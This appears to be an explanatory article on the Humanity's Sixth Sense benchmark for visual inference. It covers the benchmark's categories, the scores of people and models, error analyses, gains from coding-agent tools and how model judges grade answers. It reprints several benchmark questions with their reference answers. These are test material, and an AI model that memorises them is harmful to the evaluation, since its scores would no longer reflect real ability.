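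Small changes to the input can also change a model's answer. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tested whether models stayed consistent about which side of the body a lesion was on. On one type of MRI scan, GPT-5.4 changed its answer in 28.4% of cases when the images were in reverse order and in 12.5% when the question was reworded. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but a doctor would still need to know about them, and a score from one attempt per scan would not reveal them.

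## Humanity's Sixth Sense: working out what a scene implies

In Humanity's First Exam, everything a model needs is in the picture, so it only has to look carefully. People also draw conclusions about things a picture doesn't show, such as whether a box will fit through a door or why a man has stopped running after a bus. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collects 522 questions that require such conclusions. Scale AI, a company that labels data and tests models, released the benchmark on 8 October 2026 with Elorian, a start-up that builds visual-reasoning models.

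There are 288 questions about a single image and 234 about a silent video clip. The clips last from a few seconds to 28 minutes. Models answer in their own words. The best model at release, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% right, and 20 people got 93.1% right under the same conditions.

### Eleven kinds of inference

The questions fall into four areas and eleven narrower categories. The table gives a published example from each category, with the reference answer:

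| Area | Category | Questions | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cause | What happened before | 50 | From which side did the traveller with two dogs enter this painted landscape? | The bottom edge |
| | What is driving an event | 33 | Are the chains between the horses and the plough bearing its weight? | Yes |
| | What happens next | 51 | What would the fish hit if it kept swimming the same way? | The sandy bottom |
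| Physical and spatial logic | Hidden things and forces | 58 | Which way is the wind blowing, judging by the flag? | Towards the camera |
| | What fits | 41 | Would two more white books fit on this shelf? | Yes |
| | Another viewpoint | 50 | Can the diver see the black fish? | No |
| | What is within reach | 27 | How many white-haired people can touch the light pole without moving? | None |
| Social understanding | Thoughts and feelings | 51 | Who is paying the least attention to the meeting? | The woman looking down |
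| | Roles and unwritten rules | 59 | Who will be served next at the ice-cream stand? | The bald man with glasses |
| Abstract and contextual inference | Change and consequence | 70 | Would the falling "T" land on the stop sign? | No |
| | Patterns | 32 | Whose gaze breaks the pattern set by the others? | The man in the black beanie |

Answering these questions takes more than naming what is visible. A model can identify the diver, the coral and the black fish and still be wrong if it misjudges which way the diver is facing or what is behind the diver. In the ice-cream stand question, GPT-6 Astra chose a woman in a black dress who was already being served. To answer correctly, a model has to tell customers who are waiting from those whose turn has come.

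Human writers drafted 3,466 questions, and only 15.1% passed three rounds of review. Each question had to be answerable without special knowledge, and all the reviewers had to agree on the answer. Reviewers also rejected any question that could be answered from a sharp close-up of the relevant spot, because it would test eyesight rather than inference.

### Scores by area and by type of picture

The table gives the scores of people and of the four models that ranked highest in the paper. Each model score is an average over three attempts per question:

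| | People | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 93.1% | 53.6% | 46.6% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Images | 94.1% | 55.6% | 45.5% | 51.3% | 47.2% |
| Videos | 91.9% | 51.1% | 47.9% | 36.5% | 34.8% |
| Time and cause | 97.0% | 58.2% | 55.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| Physical and spatial logic | 94.9% | 53.6% | 45.8% | 44.9% | 37.5% |
| Social understanding | 89.1% | 46.1% | 36.4% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
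| Abstract and contextual inference | 89.2% | 55.6% | 47.4% | 55.6% | 48.4% |

Of the 25 models, 23 did worse on videos than on images, and the average difference across all 25 was 7.3 points. Models did worst on social understanding, averaging 24.4% against 34.1% for the other three areas. Three quarters of the social questions use video, compared with 37% of the others. That would explain only about three points of the ten-point gap, so the social questions seem to be harder in themselves.

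The categories are small, but the models' scores differ widely in some of them. In a separate run with one attempt per question, GPT-6 Astra answered about 6 of the 27 questions about reach correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 about 16, although Astra did better overall.

By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard of Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, with 55.4%. It was about nine questions ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the two were effectively tied. These figures predate the models released in November.

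### The letter "T" and the stop sign

One question in the change and consequence category shows a stop sign and a shop with a "WAL-MART" sign above its front. The model must say whether the letter "T" would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down. The correct answer is no, because the "T" is not directly above the stop sign. GPT-6 Astra answered yes and said that the two were vertically aligned.

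To answer, a model has to locate the two objects, predict the fall and draw the conclusion. Astra got the positions wrong, but its other two steps were sound, since something that falls straight down hits whatever is directly below it.

Most likely, the "T" is above the stop sign in the image but at a different distance from the camera. The reference answer does not mention depth, but if the two were also out of line in the image, the reviewers should have rejected the question, because a close look would have been enough to answer it. Guo and colleagues found that mistaking overlap in the image for real alignment caused 28% of the failures in this category, while working out the consequence incorrectly caused only 6%.

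Tools did not help with a similar question, which asks where a lightbulb hanging above a man would land if it fell. The correct answer is behind him, since the bulb does not light his face. Claude Opus 5 got this right on all three attempts when it only looked at the picture. It then tried again in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it could crop the picture and run programs on it. It measured the positions of the bulb and the head in pixels, drew a vertical line through the bulb and concluded that the bulb would land on the man's head. It had considered that the bulb might hang behind him, but dismissed the idea after taking these measurements, even though they contained no information about depth.

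### Failures of sight and failures of inference

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by main cause. They attributed 53% to misreading what was visible, even though the reviewers had rejected questions that tested only eyesight. They attributed another 41% to missing or misreading something the scene only implies, and 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts.

Many of the errors in the 41% may also be perception errors. In the largest group, 21% of all errors, the model missed the decisive visual cue. Counting these as perception errors would raise perception's share to about 74%, close to the 73% that Kelly and colleagues found in Humanity's First Exam, though the two teams defined the causes of error differently.

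Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes of failure from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without seeing the picture. It could tell that an answer contradicted the reference, but often not whether the model had missed a detail or seen it and misinterpreted it. This method also weakens another of the paper's findings, that different models tend to fail the same question for the same cause, because Claude was given the same question and reference answer each time, which would push it towards the same label.

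Better evidence comes from letting models look more closely. On 388 of the questions, Claude Code raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, raised GPT-6 Astra's from 54.4% to 59.3%. Guo and colleagues describe the improvements from tools as modest, which is fair for Codex but not for Claude Opus 5's gain of about 20 points.

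One question is about what a man in a 20-minute film notices that makes him approach a couple. GPT-6 Astra first answered that the woman was peering at him through opera glasses. With Codex, it made an overview of frames ten seconds apart, found the right scene, enlarged it and saw that she had dropped her handkerchief. The question is about the man's motive, but the model first got it wrong because it missed the handkerchief.

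Across four pairings of model and tool, wrong answers fell from 944 to 759. Most kinds of error became less common, but the models mistook an overlap for alignment almost as often as before, in 101 cases rather than 102. The experiment doesn't fully separate sight from inference, because the models in Claude Code also produced 12 to 14 times as much reasoning.

### How a model marks free-text answers

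Each question comes with a reference answer and a list of required points. There are 723 points in total, and 71.5% of the questions have only one. Claude Opus 5 judges whether the reply states each point, and the reply counts as correct only if it states all of them. Different wording is fine, but a reply that hedges or also gives a contradictory answer fails.

A judge of this kind can be too strict or too lenient, or favour models from its own company. To check for this, three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, marked the answers of five models. Any two judges agreed on more than 96% of the answers, and all three ranked the models in the same order. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave scores about 2.4 points lower than the average of the other two. Claude Opus 5 did not favour its own answers. It scored Claude Fable 5 about one point higher than its usual leniency would predict, which is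 too little to count as evidence of favouritism.

Agreement between judges does not show that the marks are right. All three relied on the same reference answers and none saw the pictures, so a wrong reference would mislead them all. In Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that the plough chains hang slack, but the reference answer is that they are taut. Models can share a mistake, but a person needs to check the photograph again in a case like this.

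The list of points can also include more than is needed to answer the question. When asked why a woman in a workshop takes objects from other workers, GPT-6 Astra, using Codex, said she was an inspector or supervisor checking that they had made the pieces correctly. That answers the question, but the response failed because it didn't mention that she hands the pieces back. But strict grading alone cannot explain the gap between models and people, who scored 93.1% in the same format.

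A multiple-choice test can be scored without a judge, but it lets a model eliminate options or recognise an answer it could not have produced. Free-text answers remove that help, but a model can still guess. Some questions, including the one about the "T", have only two possible answers, although Elorian writes that a model cannot pass by guessing. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% and got 67 questions right at least once in three attempts, mostly by luck on such two-answer questions. The instructions for this run told it to say when it lacked information rather than guess, so 6.6% probably understates what a model could score from the wording alone.

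### Visual Commonsense Reasoning and its successors

Researchers had already tried to test more than recognition. Visual Commonsense Reasoning, from 2019, shows a still from a film and asks, for example, why one person is pointing at another. The model picks one of four answers and then one of four justifications. Random guessing gets both right one time in 16, or about 6%. The second choice checks whether the model had a good reason for the first, but the model only has to recognise a good reason, not think of one.

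Models came close to human accuracy on the benchmark within a few years. In 2023, the model GPT4RoI made both choices correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 85.0% for people.

Guo and colleagues name VisualCOMET (2020) and Sherlock (2022), which ask about intentions, earlier events or likely continuations, among the closest predecessors of Humanity's Sixth Sense. Other tests cover one part of the subject, such as predicting collisions in simulated scenes or inferring what people in a video believe. Humanity's Sixth Sense combines these subjects, uses real photographs and films, and includes only questions that reviewers thought could be settled from the scene.

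One question asks what caused a pile of debris, and the reference answer is that the picture does not show the cause. GPT-6 Astra answered that an earthquake had probably toppled the gravestones. A multiple-choice version would have to include "cannot be determined" as an option, which would give the model a hint.

### What the human score rests on

The 93.1% corresponds to 486 correct answers out of 522, or one answer per question, so each of the 20 people answered about 26 questions on average. Twenty people are too few to show how much individuals differ, but a gap of almost 40 points is far too large to be an accident of the sample. People still scored 85.7% on the 63 answers they marked as unsure.

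The reviewers dropped any question on which they disagreed, which favours people. The paper describes no step that kept questions because models failed them, so the selection does not seem to have worked directly against models. In VISTA, an earlier visual benchmark from Scale Labs, each question was designed to challenge at least one prominent model. The gap between people and models on Humanity's Sixth Sense is therefore less likely to come from selection than the gaps on tests built from known failures.

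Elorian has a commercial interest in the result, although none of its own models are in the comparison. Fast Company Middle East reports that its founder, Andrew Dai, claims Elorian's models beat Gemini 3 Pro on some visual benchmarks, which he declined to name.

The reference answers are least certain for the social questions. In the question about the meeting, GPT-6 Astra chose a man who was looking at the camera instead of the speaker. The reference answer is a woman who was looking down, but she may have been taking notes. Guo and colleagues accept that their annotators may come from a narrow group, and they treat the scores on thoughts and feelings as a measure of agreement with those annotators, not of what the people in the pictures were thinking.
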